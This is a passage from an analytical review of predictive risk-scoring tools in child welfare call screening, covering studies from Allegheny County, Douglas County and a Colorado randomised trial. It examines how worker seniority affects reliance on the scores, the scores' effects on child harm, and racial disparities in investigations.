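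Optional scores had small effects in Douglas County and the western county, so an optional score is unlikely to change many of these decisions. A default also affects workers who are undecided or in a hurry. One Allegheny screener, who had been surprised by some of the supervisors' choices before the tool arrived, thought decisions had since become somewhat more consistent.

The county's figures are a good reason to use the model, but they don't show how many children a default would protect from harm. They group families by the model's own scores, and the foster care figures count removals rather than injuries. And more consistent decisions help only if the default is usually better than the decision it replaces.

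Opponents of firm defaults can cite cases where workers had important information that the model lacked. In one Allegheny referral, a screener thought the score was high mainly because the tool had included the child's father, who was in jail and had no contact with the child. The workers overrode the score. In another, the score was low, but the caller raised concerns about a visiting relative who was missing from the model's data, and the workers screened the referral in. A default makes such decisions harder, especially if each one requires a written explanation and counts towards an override rate that managers monitor.

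Defaults could also make a software fault more harmful. In 2016 and 2017, Allegheny's tool often displayed scores that were too low, but workers still investigated many of the families. If the same fault occurred under the 2024 rules and gave two children aged 8 and 11 a score of 9 instead of 16, the software would select screen-out without showing the screener the 9. She could still check the family's records, but she would have to justify going against a default instead of just discounting a number.

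The 2023 evaluation cannot settle the argument. GPS screen-ins rose by 2 percentage points overall, while the chance that the agency accepted a child for services after a GPS investigation fell by 8 points. This decline could mean that the high-risk protocol was sending caseworkers to families who needed no help. But acceptances also fell after CPS referrals, which the county had to investigate regardless of the score, so other policy changes probably explain at least part of the GPS decline.

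The county could learn more by comparing referrals with scores of 17 and 18. Their predicted risks should be close, but in households with a child under 16, only a score of 18 triggers the high-risk default. A sharp jump in investigations from 17 to 18 would show that the protocol itself was changing decisions. The county could then check whether the extra investigations found children who needed help.

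## Age, seniority and trust in the software

Colleagues in the same office use the same software differently, even though they work under the same rules and deadlines. Age is an obvious explanation, but people who call a worker "older" may mean that she is older in years, that she has more seniority (length of service in the job), or that she decided cases before the tool existed. Or they may be assuming that she is less at ease with technology.

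Age and seniority often go together, but not always. For example, a former teacher might become a call screener at 52, a year after her county introduces a risk score, so she has never screened a referral without one. Her colleague might be 31, having joined at 23 and screened thousands of referrals before the score was introduced. If the colleague ignores the score more often, the reason could be her experience of screening without it, but not greater age.

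The right response also depends on the cause. A worker who finds the software hard to use may need help with it, but one who learned to judge a family from the raw records may understand it well and still disagree with it.

### Senior and junior screeners in Allegheny County

The most detailed evidence concerns whether workers had decided cases before the tool existed. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, studied 28,736 referrals that Allegheny County received between December 2016 and December 2019. They left out referrals on which workers had no choice, and workers screened in 42 percent of the rest.

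The researchers divided the county's 76 screeners into three groups:

| Group | Definition | Screeners | Referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior | Handled at least 300 referrals before the tool arrived and 300 after | 11 | 11,680 |
| Junior | Started after the tool arrived and handled at least 300 | 16 | 9,803 |
| Temporary | Everyone else | 49 | 7,253 |

The study did not measure age or comfort with technology, and it measured seniority only roughly. A caseworker who had visited families for 15 years and moved to the call office in 2017 would count as junior. The temporary group is mostly people the county hired to help with the workload, but it would also include a permanent screener who left before reaching 300 referrals.

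The three groups received referrals with similar scores, averaging 13.3 for senior workers and 13.0 for each of the other two groups. Supervisors said they sometimes gave more complex cases to experienced screeners, so the referrals may have differed in ways the score did not capture.

Cheng and Chouldechova used a linear probability model, which treats the chance of screening in as a straight line that rises with the score. Each group had its own starting level and its own slope:

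Chance of screening in = group's starting level + (group's slope × score on the screen) + effects of the referral, month and supervisor

The referral details included the type of allegation, the number and ages of the children, and whether the law required the caller to report abuse.

At a score of 13, junior workers screened in about 12 percentage points fewer referrals than senior workers before any adjustment. Taking account of the month and the supervisor reduced the gap to about 4 points, and adding the details of the referral brought it to about 6. The full model gives these differences from senior workers, in percentage points:

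| Score on the screen | Junior | Temporary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | −3 |
| 10 | −7 | −4 |
| 20 | −4 | −5 |

At every score, the estimates show that senior screeners are more likely than junior screeners to screen in a referral with the same characteristics, although one sentence in the paper states the reverse. The abstract's phrase "far more likely" fits the unadjusted gap better than the adjusted one. Still, a gap of 6 percentage points means 60 more investigations for every 1,000 referrals.

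Senior workers may have been more cautious, or supervisors may have given them referrals that sounded more serious in ways the data did not record. The researchers also had no good measure of which children were in danger, so the study can't show whether the extra investigations were worthwhile.

### How closely each group tracked the score

Junior workers investigated less often, but their decisions followed the score slightly more closely. Each extra point on the score raised the chance of screening in by 0.78 percentage points for senior workers, 1.09 for junior workers and 0.71 for temporary workers. If two otherwise similar referrals scored 5 and 15, a senior worker would be about 8 percentage points more likely to screen in the second, and a junior worker about 11.

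That 3-point difference has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 6, so it could be very small. It also comes from only 11 senior and 16 junior screeners, so a few people with unusual habits could change it a lot.

Timing may also explain some of it. The county's scoring fault lasted until February 2019. Cheng and Chouldechova estimated the effect of the score separately for referrals about Black and white children before and after the repair. From December 2016 to July 2018, a ten-point rise in the score went with a rise of about 6 percentage points in the screen-in rate. From February to December 2019, it went with a rise of about 19 points. The county had also introduced the second version of its model by then, so the repair may not be the only reason for the increase.

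Junior workers joined during the study, so more of their referrals probably came from the later period, when everyone may have been following the score more closely. The main model let the overall screen-in rate vary by month, but it used a single slope for each group over the three years. By a rough calculation, timing could explain the whole difference in slopes if the later period's share of referrals was about 23 percentage points higher for junior workers than for senior workers. A gap that large is plausible for people who joined partway through. A better test would compare the groups' slopes within the same months.

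Even a real difference in slopes would not prove that junior workers relied more on the score, because they may have looked more closely at families' histories.

### Lower agreement without distrust

An agency that simply counted how often each worker agreed with the software could badly misread a difference like the one in Allegheny County. Suppose the software flags 40 of 100 referrals for investigation, and two workers each decide all 100:

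| | Junior worker | Senior worker |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged referrals screened in | 32 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Unflagged referrals screened in | 8 of 60 | 24 of 60 |
| Total screened in | 40 | 60 |
| Decisions that agree with the software | 84 | 72 |

The junior worker agrees with the software on 84 referrals, because she screens in 32 that it flagged and screens out 52 that it did not. The senior worker agrees on only 72, even though she follows 90 percent of the flags, compared with 80 percent for the junior worker. Her agreement is lower because she also investigates 24 families the software did not flag.

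A worker who disagrees with the software may simply think that a lower level of risk justifies a visit. Suppose that, out of 100 referrals, the software flags the 40 that score 13 or more, and she investigates the 60 that score 9 or more. She will disagree with the software on the 20 that score from 9 to 12, even though she bases every decision on the score. Anyone who investigates 60 of these referrals will disagree with the software on at least 20, whichever ones they choose.

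A worker who investigated every family would follow every flag without looking at the screen, so following more flags doesn't prove that the senior worker trusts the software more. Comparing how each worker handles flagged and unflagged referrals is more informative. The senior worker's screen-in rate is 50 percentage points higher for flagged referrals, and the junior worker's is 67 points higher. The junior worker's decisions track the software more closely, but by less than their totals suggest.

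In Allegheny County, too, senior workers seem to have followed the tool's strongest warnings at least as often as junior workers. Among referrals that had a correct score and triggered the county's original rule on supervisor approval, the county screened in about 11 percentage points fewer of those handled by junior workers than of those handled by senior workers. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −22 points to zero, and supervisors made the final decision.

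### Wrong scores and race

If senior workers' judgement made them better at catching the software's mistakes, their decisions during the scoring fault should have shown it. Cheng and Chouldechova had both the displayed and recalculated scores for 14,475 referrals from December 2016 to July 2018. They compared referrals with the same displayed score to see whether workers investigated more often when that score was too low.

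Among the 12,981 referrals that did not trigger the supervisor rule, all three groups of workers were more likely to screen in a referral when its score was too low than when it was correct. The increase was 14 percentage points for senior workers, 15 for junior workers and 14 for temporary workers. When the score was too high, the changes were −2, +2 and −1 points respectively, all small enough to be due to chance.

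The similar figures for scores that were too low are fairly strong evidence against a large effect of experience. Judging from the standard errors, and treating the two estimates as independent, junior workers' increase could plausibly have been anywhere from 4 points smaller to 6 points larger than senior workers'. But the test covers only one kind of mistake, which workers could catch by looking up the family's records. Seniority might help more when the records are complete but misleading.

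One hint of this came from the 1,494 referrals that did trigger the supervisor rule. When a senior worker handled a referral whose score was too high, the county screened it in about 5 percentage points less often than when the score was correct. The other groups showed no such reduction. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that senior screeners may be better at explaining to a supervisor why a family does not need an investigation. However, the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24).

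The researchers also asked whether experience changed how workers treated referrals about Black and white children. They counted a referral as being about Black children if at least one child on it was Black. Before the repair, workers screened in 3.5 percentage points more referrals about Black children than about white children with the same displayed score. The gap almost disappeared once they accounted for whether the score was too low or too high, because the tool had overstated the risk more often for white children.

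The fault can't explain the gap after February 2019, because the displayed scores were correct by then. In that period, workers were 5.5 percentage points more likely to screen in a referral about a Black child at the same score. This gap fell to 0.7 points (standard error 0.9) after adjusting for the details of the referral. The three groups did not differ significantly before the repair (p = 0.34) or after it (p = 0.19).

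So the study gives no reason to think that senior and junior workers treated race differently. It doesn't rule out racial bias shared by both groups, or bias among callers. If callers are quicker to allege certain problems when a family is Black, adjusting for the allegation removes part of the disparity from the estimate. Cheng and Chouldechova acknowledge a similar problem with the score, which uses historical records that may reflect bias.

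### What is known about age itself

No published study appears to compare how child welfare workers of different ages respond to a risk score. The closest studies either have too few participants or cover a different kind of software or a different job.

In her *Interview Questions*, Snow asked practitioners separately about their age, years in the field and feelings about technology. This is the right way to distinguish them, but her 13 interviews are too few to reliably estimate an effect of age.

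Foster and Stiffman (2009), in *Child Welfare Workers' Adoption of Decision Support Technology*, noted that little research existed on such systems in child welfare. They followed 28 workers for a year after the workers received software for finding services to refer clients to. The software did not score risk, so workers who ignored it were not rejecting a risk prediction.

In *Facilitators and Barriers to Social Workers' Adoption of Technological Decision Support Systems*, Foster and Stiffman (2008) observed 19 social workers on the job. Ten were reluctant to change how they worked, seven said they lacked time, seven preferred service providers they already knew, and five had trouble with software malfunctions. The researchers concluded that failure to adopt the software had little to do with workers' attitudes to it and more to do with the effort of learning about new providers and new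 ways of making referrals. That effort could be greater for long-serving workers with many contacts, regardless of their age or computer skills.

Age might also affect how workers judge families, with or without software. *Child welfare attitudes risk assessments and intervention recommendations* (2020) cites 2010 work by Regehr and colleagues that found no association between professionals' ages and their risk assessments. The 2020 paper also describes larger differences between countries. Canadian social workers made stricter assessments than Israeli ones and recommended removal more often, and Croatian social workers were more likely than Swedish ones to favour removal. Anyone comparing older workers in one country with younger workers in another could easily mistake a difference in national practice for an effect of age.

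Swedish research on other kinds of care work has mostly found no effect of age on the use of technology. *Exploring organizational readiness for the early adoption of a digital obesity prevention programme* followed 83 child health nurses for about 20 weeks. The number of families a nurse registered for the programme did not correlate significantly with her age, her time at her current workplace or her total experience in child healthcare. However, 34 nurses never registered a family, so a weak effect of age would have been hard to detect. Nurses registered slightly more families where colleagues seemed readier for the change, although this result was borderline.

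In *Views of Swedish Elder Care Personnel on Ongoing Digital Transformation*, age was also unrelated to how often staff experimented with new technology, but women were more likely than men to say they did not experiment very often (56 percent versus 36 percent). Child welfare workers are mostly women in many places, so researchers who compare age groups should check that the groups have a similar share of women. In *Exploring Opportunities and Risks in Decision Support Technologies for Social Workers*, Schneider, Maier and colleagues (2022) studied decision support itself, but in services for disabled people in Germany.

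American social workers seem to fit the Swedish pattern, at least in their opinions. *Attitudes on Technology Studied*, an undated article from the National Association of Social Workers (NASW), reports that two generations of social workers agreed about technology more than they disagreed. By contrast, QIC-WD, a US centre that works on the child welfare workforce, summarises research in which age, tenure and gender could all affect how workers perceived technology. Both sources concern technology in general, and a worker who likes video calls may still object to software that scores families.

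The clearest contrary result comes from an online survey of 76 child welfare legal professionals in the United States, conducted between September 2024 and February 2025. Younger attorneys were more likely to have positive views of AI tools or to know about them, as were men and attorneys who worked for state agencies. The survey also asked how willing respondents would be to rely on hypothetical tools with different error rates. More experienced attorneys and women had the greatest relative gains in trust as the tools became more accurate.

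This last result is a reason not to treat low trust as a fixed trait of experienced people. It may mean that experienced people pay more attention to accuracy, although people who start with little trust also have more room to gain it. But lawyers have different training and duties from social workers. Only 16 percent of the respondents, or about 12 people, knew that anyone had used an AI tool in one of their cases, so most were giving opinions about something they had never knowingly encountered at work.

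### Possible reasons for a difference

If workers with experience from before the tool do follow its scores a little less closely, one reason might be what they learned from earlier cases. A screener who has handled hundreds of custody disputes may recognise details that the model doesn't use but that make an allegation more or less credible. She should then rely less on the score and be better at going against it when it is wrong. The Allegheny data fit the first prediction weakly and don't support the second. Temporary workers also followed the score about as loosely as senior workers, although most had probably screened far fewer referrals.

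Bad experiences with earlier systems are a more convincing explanation for some workers' distrust. One practitioner in Snow's study gave up on a tool because its records were out of date, though a colleague kept using it, so bad experiences don't always lead to rejection. Longer service gives people more chances to have such experiences, so a 30-year-old may remember several failed child welfare systems while a 50-year-old who has just entered social work remembers none.

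The Allegheny results fit somewhat better with the explanation that workers follow the tool more closely when they learn the job with it from the start. Junior workers followed the score more closely than both senior and temporary workers, and the difference from temporary workers was statistically significant (p = 0.016). Regular use from the beginning might make the score a normal part of a decision. Similarly, in the project that Foster and Stiffman followed, only workers who started using the software soon after training continued to use it, and further exposure and encouragement did not persuade the others. However, the early users may have been the people who found the software useful, in which case starting early didn't cause them to continue.

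Workers may not rely on a score more as they spend more time with it, since the tool's effects faded in the western county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied. Cheng and Chouldechova recommend measuring years of screening with the tool separately from years of screening without it. The senior workers in their study had both kinds of experience, and some had used the tool for longer than junior workers who joined in 2018.

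New workers might also follow the score because they feel insecure and don't want to contradict something their managers endorse. *Exploring Predictors of Counselors' Acceptance of Virtual Reality Exposure Therapy* offers some support from another profession. Other people's views and working conditions had more influence on younger counsellors' intentions to use a new therapy tool, while older counsellors' intentions depended mainly on whether they thought it would improve their work. The researchers suggest that younger counsellors are more sensitive to outside influences because experienced supervisors guide them. However, the study measured intentions rather than actual use, and the younger counsellors were also less experienced.

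By contrast, *Age Differences in Technology Adoption Decisions* (2000), an older study of 118 workers outside child welfare, found that attitudes to a new software system influenced its use more among younger workers than among older ones. So being younger does not seem to make people generally more willing to adopt what others want them to use.

The Allegheny results also count against a simple version of the insecurity explanation. Temporary workers presumably had the least secure jobs, but they did not follow the score more closely than senior workers. If junior workers feared blame after a child's death, they should have investigated more families than senior workers, but they investigated fewer. Insecurity might still affect particular decisions, such as whether to challenge a mandatory flag in front of a supervisor, but the estimates for flagged referrals show no such effect.

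Finally, the workers who stay in the job may differ from those who leave. Saxena and colleagues cite an average stay of less than two years for US child welfare caseworkers, so many leave before researchers could count them as experienced. Suppose ten screeners like a new tool and ten dislike it, and six of those who dislike it soon resign. Ten of the remaining 14 like the tool, so the senior workers will seem fairly content with it, although none of them has changed their mind.

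Cheng and Chouldechova counted screeners as senior only if they had handled 300 referrals after the tool arrived. If the strongest opponents left before reaching that number, the study would understate how much experienced workers originally disliked the tool. Experienced screeners who stayed did shift their decisions towards the model's risk estimates after the launch, but nobody has reported how those who left had used the tool.

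A direct test of age would need far more workers than one county has. Suppose that younger workers follow wrong advice 50 percent of the time and older workers 40 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, researchers would need about 385 decisions on wrong advice from each age group if the decisions were independent. But decisions by the same person tend to be similar. If each worker judged ten such cases and the correlation between one worker's decisions was 0.1, each group would need about 730 decisions, or 73 workers. Allegheny County had 27 senior and junior screeners combined. To separate age from seniority, researchers would also have to recruit enough older newcomers and younger veterans, probably from many agencies.

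## Effects on child safety, accuracy and racial disparities

Workers often disagree about the same family even without software. In *Unwanted variability in child welfare decision-making*, Nordmo, Wilkins and Nordmo (2025) asked 49 Norwegian child welfare workers to read ten invented cases and rate the care each child was getting from 1 (severe neglect) to 9 (normal care). For some cases, the ratings looked almost random. Overall agreement, measured by Gwet's AC2, was 0.50 (95 percent confidence interval 0.40 to 0.60), where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

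Some workers were stricter than others across all ten cases. The researchers call this level noise and attribute 24.7 percent of the variation to it. The rest is pattern noise, where a worker is stricter than a colleague about one family and more lenient about the next. The estimate for level noise is probably too high, because workers' averages over only ten cases would differ somewhat by chance. The method would give about 10 percent even if no worker were consistently stricter than the others. Allowing for this reduces level noise to about 16 percent. Telling workers that they are stricter than most of their colleagues might reduce level noise, but it would do little about pattern noise, which accounts for more of the variation.

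Six months later, 44 workers rated specific concerns in the same cases, such as violence or drug use, and the researchers averaged each worker's ratings. Agreement was 0.54. Chance could easily explain the difference from the earlier figure, so splitting the judgement into parts did not clearly improve agreement.

These were individual ratings, and Norwegian services make major decisions in teams, which may be more consistent. The study also can't show which workers were right. Nordmo and colleagues cite British studies, also using written cases, in which social workers' forecasts about families were on average close to chance. There seems to be plenty of room for software to help, but it could also make workers agree on the wrong decision. Researchers have to track what happens to the children to find out whether software makes them safer.

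### A trial with 4,681 children

Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills ran a randomised trial from November 2020 to March 2022 in one of Colorado's largest counties, which they do not name. The figures here come from the February 2026 version of their paper, *Better Together?*. Each weekday morning, three or four teams of about five social workers decided which new referrals to investigate, and they screened in about 30 percent.

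The tool resembled Douglas County's and also left out the current report. The predicted chance of removal within two years was 14 percent at a score of 15 and 48 percent at 20. The teams had no rule for what to do with a high score, and the investigators who later visited families had no access to the tool.

Grimon and Mills randomised households, using the mother to keep track of families whose members moved between homes. A family kept its assignment if somebody reported it again. When a team looked up a family in the control group, the screen showed no score. In the treatment group, teams wrote down the score in at least 73 percent of cases. The researchers compared children by assignment, whether or not the team had looked at the score. This keeps the two groups comparable but dilutes any effect of using the tool.

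To measure harm, they linked the children to hospital records from across the state. They started counting 30 days after assignment, because an investigation can itself lead to a medical examination. The six kinds of visit they counted overlap, so one visit can appear in several rows:

| Kind of hospital visit | Visits per 1,000 children without the tool | Change with the tool | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
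| High priority (emergency, urgent or trauma) | 543 | −13% | 0.11 |
| Injury | 166 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 137 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Substance abuse or exposure | 79 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Assault or self-harm | 15 | −34% | 0.14 |
| Diagnosis of maltreatment | 12 | −16% | 0.59 |

The 21 percent fall in injuries amounts to about 34 fewer visits per 1,000 children. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 43 percent to a rise of about 2 percent. None of the six results is statistically significant by itself at the usual 5 percent level. They all point in the same direction, but they are not independent evidence because the categories overlap.

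The researchers also put the six measures on a common scale and averaged them into a harm index. Children in the tool group scored 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046). By comparison, children who entered foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher than those who did not.

The p-value of 0.046 depends partly on how the researchers built the index. They chose the six measures in advance, but not how to combine them. When they instead counted separate visits of any of these kinds, the fall was 13 percent, with a p-value of 0.10. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their study plans, also lists outcomes such as discussion time, the amount of text teams typed and the screen-in rate. With this many outcomes, one or two could be statistically significant by chance.

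Children in the tool group were less likely to be among the most severely harmed. About 0.6 percent of them fell in the top 1 percent of the whole sample on the harm index, compared with about 1.5 percent of the control group (p = 0.004). But this is a difference of only about 20 children, and the researchers had not planned the test in advance. Their estimate that the tool saved the public about $1.25 million, against costs of about $280,000 over two years, is also uncertain because it is based on the same 20 children.

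Other checks also suggest that the effect was real. Overall hospital use did not fall significantly, so families do not seem to have simply stopped seeking care. For 11 percent of the children assigned to the tool, the score was temporarily unavailable when teams tried to open it, and these children did about as well as the control group. The researchers found no clear effect on removals or new referrals, but the trial was so small that it had only about a 20 percent chance of detecting a 15 percent change in removals.

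The true effect on injuries may well be smaller than 21 percent, because trials with a low chance of detecting an effect tend to overestimate the effects they do detect. Grimon and Mills report that this chance, called power, was 73 percent for injuries, but they assume that the true effect equals the one they observed and use a 10 percent significance threshold. If the true effect were half as large, the power would be only about 30 percent.

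### How outcomes could improve without more high-score investigations

The tool did not lead teams to investigate more families, or more of the children with the highest scores. A child who scored 20 was about as likely to be investigated as a child who scored 5, whether or not teams had the tool. An agency that tracked how closely decisions followed the scores would have concluded that the tool had no effect.

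Teams could still have chosen better among children with similar scores. Suppose a team has time to investigate one of two children who both scored 18. Both have long files of equal length. A caseworker visited the first child last month, and nothing has changed since. A man with a history of violence has just moved in with the second. If the team investigates the second child instead of the first, the number of investigations and the average score of the investigated children stay the same, but the second child may be safer.

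The law can also require a visit to a child with a low score, or prohibit one to a child with a high score. An investigation does not always help a child at high risk of harm. Among children with the highest score, 30 percent had already had an investigation in the previous year, and another might have helped little.

To test whether teams with the tool chose better, Grimon and Mills compared later harm among the children each group screened out. The harm index was 0.06 standard deviations lower in the tool group (p ≈ 0.07).

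Stronger evidence comes from the children whom teams did investigate. Investigators found injuries on about 11 percent of these children in the tool group, compared with 6 percent in the control group. These figures come from the agency's records rather than the hospitals', and the investigators did not have the score when they looked for injuries. Among children with scores of 16 to 20, teams with the tool also tended to investigate those with more past hospital visits for harm-related reasons, although they could not see medical histories.

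Better choices may not explain the whole fall in harm. Screened-out children made up about 70 percent of the sample, so a fall of 0.06 among them accounts for about 0.04 of the overall fall of 0.05. Better choices could produce a fall that large only if investigations prevented essentially all the extra harm that the newly chosen children would otherwise have suffered, which seems optimistic. The overall effect may be smaller than the estimate, or teams may also have made better use of family visitors and other voluntary services, which the researchers could not measure well.

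### What changed in the teams' discussions

The researchers think the score let teams pay more attention to new information, such as who was now looking after the child and whether the family's situation had changed, because it summarised long files for them.

The researchers looked for signs of this in the notes that teams typed during meetings. Teams with the tool were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody (p = 0.059) and 4.3 points more likely to use words about time or urgency, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate" (p = 0.039). These differences are small, since well over half of the notes already contained such words. They also used a language model to sort the notes into 131 topics, then tried to predict from the topics whether a team had the tool. The predictions had an AUC of about 0.55, only slightly better than guessing.

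The types of referral that benefited also fit the explanation. Nearly all the reduction in harm came from the half or so of referrals whose notes contained a sign of uncertainty, such as a question mark or the word "unclear". The pattern was similar for discussions that lasted at least 15 minutes and for children with a recent hospital visit.

None of this shows directly that teams reasoned better. They might have written "prior" more often because they were discussing the score. Grimon and Mills also cannot rule out that seeing any number reminded teams to think about the family's history. Researchers could test this by giving some teams a short written summary of the history with no score. If those teams chose as well as teams that saw the score, the prediction would add little.

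The explanation fits what workers in Douglas County did when a score surprised them. They reviewed the family's history again for reasons to reject the score, so even a score they rejected could have affected what they discussed.

### Would it have helped to follow the score more closely?

Grimon and Mills ran two simulations to estimate what would have happened if the score had counted for more. In the first, the score made every decision. They ranked the control group by score and assumed that the county would investigate the top 30 percent. They then had to work out how much harm each child would have suffered:

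| Teams' actual decision | Simulated decision | Harm in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Investigate | As observed |
| Screen out | Screen out | As observed |
| Investigate | Screen out | As observed, assuming the child would be no worse off without the investigation |
| Screen out | Investigate | Observed harm minus an assumed benefit, *R* |

The formula for the last row is:

Simulated harm = the larger of (observed harm − *R*) and the lowest possible harm

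If an investigation lowers the harm index by an *R* of 0.5 standard deviations, a child's index of 1.2 falls to 0.7. The index of a child with no hospital visits stays at the minimum, because an investigation cannot prevent visits that never happened. Nobody knows the true value of *R*, so the researchers tried a range.

The third row favors the algorithm by assuming that the county could cancel investigations without hurting anyone. Even so, when *R* was below 1, average harm in the simulation was slightly higher than among the children whose teams actually had the tool, though the difference was not statistically significant. For larger values of *R*, the results were about equal. The paper's abstract states that people working with the algorithm would outperform automation. The simulation supports the weaker claim that automation did no better, even under favorable assumptions.

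The test also covers only this model, and a model that used the caller's report might do better alone. State law would have prevented the county from adopting the simulated policy.

In the second simulation, the researchers tested whether teams should have followed high scores a little more often. They looked at screened-out children who scored 20. Without the tool, these children's later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above the control group's average, so teams were missing some who needed help. With the tool, it was about 0.1 above. Requiring teams to investigate every child who scored 20 could therefore have prevented less harm once teams could see the score.

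This is some evidence against adding a mandatory rule in that county, but the difference between the two groups was uncertain (p = 0.07). The researchers also measured how much harm the screened-out children suffered, not how much of it an investigation would have prevented, so a child with average harm might still have benefited from one.

### Why the Douglas County trial found less

Nobody has yet repeated the Colorado result. The earlier trial in Douglas County is of limited use as a comparison because it was poorly suited to detecting an effect on children. *Douglas County Decision Aid*, a page by the tool's developers at the Centre for Social Data Analytics, describes a year-long trial that began in February 2019. Their technical report, *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (2019), says the evaluation was independent.

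Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman carried out the trial. According to Grimon and Mills, a 2022 draft of the results reported a small reduction in discussion time and some change in investigation rates. The trial had too little statistical power to detect effects on what happened to families later.

This is partly because Douglas County randomised teams on particular days instead of households. A family whose first referral went to a team without the score could get a team with the score the next time. If half the meetings had the score, a family with three referrals would have only a one in eight chance of never being scored. Researchers can still compare families by their first meeting, but many in the control group will have been scored by the end, so any difference between the groups will shrink. Comparing families who were ever scored with those who never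 were would probably be biased, because families with more referrals are more likely to be scored at least once and were probably at higher risk to begin with.

Randomising whole meetings also reduces the amount of independent information. The filmed meetings in Douglas County covered about five referrals each. If decisions within a meeting had a correlation of 0.1, for example, 1,000 referrals would provide as much information as about 710 independent ones. The COVID-19 pandemic then disrupted the trial.

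Workers may also have used the two tools differently. Trainers in the later trial used examples to show why a score could not settle a decision, and workers knew what went into the score. Some Douglas County workers wrongly thought their score used criminal records. If the benefit comes from knowing what the score leaves out, a team that misunderstands the score might gain less from it. But the counties, years and outcome data also differed, so we can't tell how much the training mattered.

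The Douglas County trial could easily have missed a benefit as large as the one found in the later trial, so it neither contradicts nor confirms that result. The best evidence that these scores protect children from injury therefore still comes from a single county.

### Race, sex and income in the Colorado trial

In the control group of the later trial, the harm index was higher for Black, Hispanic and low-income children than for other children, and higher for girls than for boys. With the tool, these gaps were 50 to 80 percent smaller, but none of the reductions was statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a significant joint test (p < 0.01), but Grimon and Mills later traced this result to an error in how they used their statistical software.

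They argue that the estimates are still informative. Before the trial, a policymaker might have thought that any effect from a 200 percent reduction in a gap to a 200 percent increase was equally likely. After seeing the results, that policymaker could mostly rule out that the tool had widened the gaps by ethnicity, sex or income. The results for Black children are too uncertain to rule out a wider gap.

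The tool may also have reduced unnecessary investigations of Black families. Without it, teams investigated Black children about 20 percentage points more often than other children. Among children with below-median scores, the gap was 60 points. With the tool, low-scoring Black children were about as likely to be investigated as other low-scoring children, and the researchers saw no sign that more of them came to harm.

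The 60-point gap is very large but uncertain, because only 170 of the 4,681 children were Black. After the researchers divided them by score and by access to the tool, the smallest group could have had as few as 23 children. If teams investigated half of a group that size, the 95 percent confidence interval for the investigation rate would run from about 30 to 70 percent. The true uncertainty is greater, because siblings share a decision and 23 children might come from only about ten families. The study was also too small to rule out extra harm to the Black children whom teams no longer investigated.

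In the simulation where decisions were based on the score alone, there were significantly more investigations of Hispanic and low-income children than when teams decided without the score. The estimated gaps in investigation rates by race, ethnicity, sex and income were all smallest when teams made the decision and could see the score.

### Two comparisons in Allegheny County

Findings on racial disparities in Allegheny County seem to conflict. Cheng and colleagues (2022), a different team from Cheng and Chouldechova, compared the decisions of workers who had the tool with a simulated policy that followed the tool alone, and concluded that workers reduced the racial disparities in the algorithm's decisions. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, compared workers' decisions before and after the county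 introduced the tool, and concluded that the tool reduced the racial disparities in those decisions.

Both conclusions can be true. In the following example, the first two figures are close to those that Rittenhouse and colleagues report, and the third is invented:

| Who decides | Screen-in rate for Black children minus rate for white children |
|---|---|
| Workers without the tool | 11 points |
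| Workers with the tool | 8 points |
| The tool alone | 15 points |

Here, the gap for workers with the tool is 7 points smaller than for the tool alone and 3 points smaller than for workers without it. An agency deciding whether to buy a tool should compare workers without it to workers with it (the first two rows). An agency deciding whether workers may override a tool it already has should compare workers with the tool to the tool alone (the last two rows). But the tool-only policy is hypothetical. The county never meant the score to replace workers, and real staff under such a policy might change what they enter into the system.

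Rittenhouse and colleagues studied 79,725 referrals from 2010 to 2019 on which the county had discretion. They counted a referral as Black if at least one child on it was Black. Before the county adopted the tool, workers screened in referrals about Black children 10.9 percentage points more often than those about white children. Afterwards, the gap was 3.3 points smaller. Among referrals with the same risk score and similar circumstances, the gap fell from 6.4 points to about 3.3.

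Overall, the gap narrowed mainly because workers investigated fewer referrals about Black children, whose screen-in rate fell by about 4 percentage points while the rate for white children hardly changed. At the highest scores, where the county's default was to investigate, screen-ins rose more for white children than for Black children, and the gap fell by 6 points, or about two-thirds. The researchers think the default drove much of this, so a county that shows workers a score without a default may not get the same result.

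Racial gaps also varied less from screener to screener after the tool was introduced. The researchers looked at 29 screeners who had handled at least 20 referrals in each period. Before the tool, a few had much larger gaps than their colleagues. A gap based on 20 referrals can be large by chance, but the change is towards the sort of consistency that the Norwegian workers lacked.

The main difficulty is that the whole county started using the tool at once, so the comparison assumes that the racial gap would otherwise have stayed the same. Another policy or a change in who was calling could have reduced it. However, the gap fell sharply in 2016, the year the tool arrived, and had not been steadily declining before that. It then partly returned, except among the highest-risk referrals.

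For removals, the researchers used a better comparison group, the referrals that state law required the county to investigate. The tool could not affect these referrals at the screening stage. Relative to this group, the racial gap in removals within three months fell by 1.7 percentage points, or about half. The estimate is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06).

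### Whether the smaller gaps were also fairer

A smaller gap is not necessarily fairer. If Black children in a county were in danger more often, equal investigation rates would leave more of them without help. Rittenhouse and colleagues therefore also estimated the gap between Black and white children who had the same chance of entering foster care within six months if the agency left them at home. This gap was about 9 to 10 points before the tool and 6 to 7 afterwards.

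They also counted two kinds of mistake. A false negative was a referral that workers screened out although a child on it entered foster care within six months. A false positive was one that workers investigated without finding enough evidence to support any allegation. Per 1,000 referrals, the numbers were:

| | Before the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| False negatives, white children | 15 | 12 |
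| False negatives, Black children | 30 | 27 |
| False positives, white children | 217 | 178 |
| False positives, Black children | 248 | 202 |

The fall in false positives is encouraging, because false positives rose over the same period among referrals that the county had to investigate. The fall in false negatives is harder to interpret. If workers investigate a family and a judge removes the child the next day, the referral no longer counts as a false negative, but the child still enters foster care. The figures suggest that workers investigated more of the families whose children would later be removed, but they don't show that the children suffered less harm.

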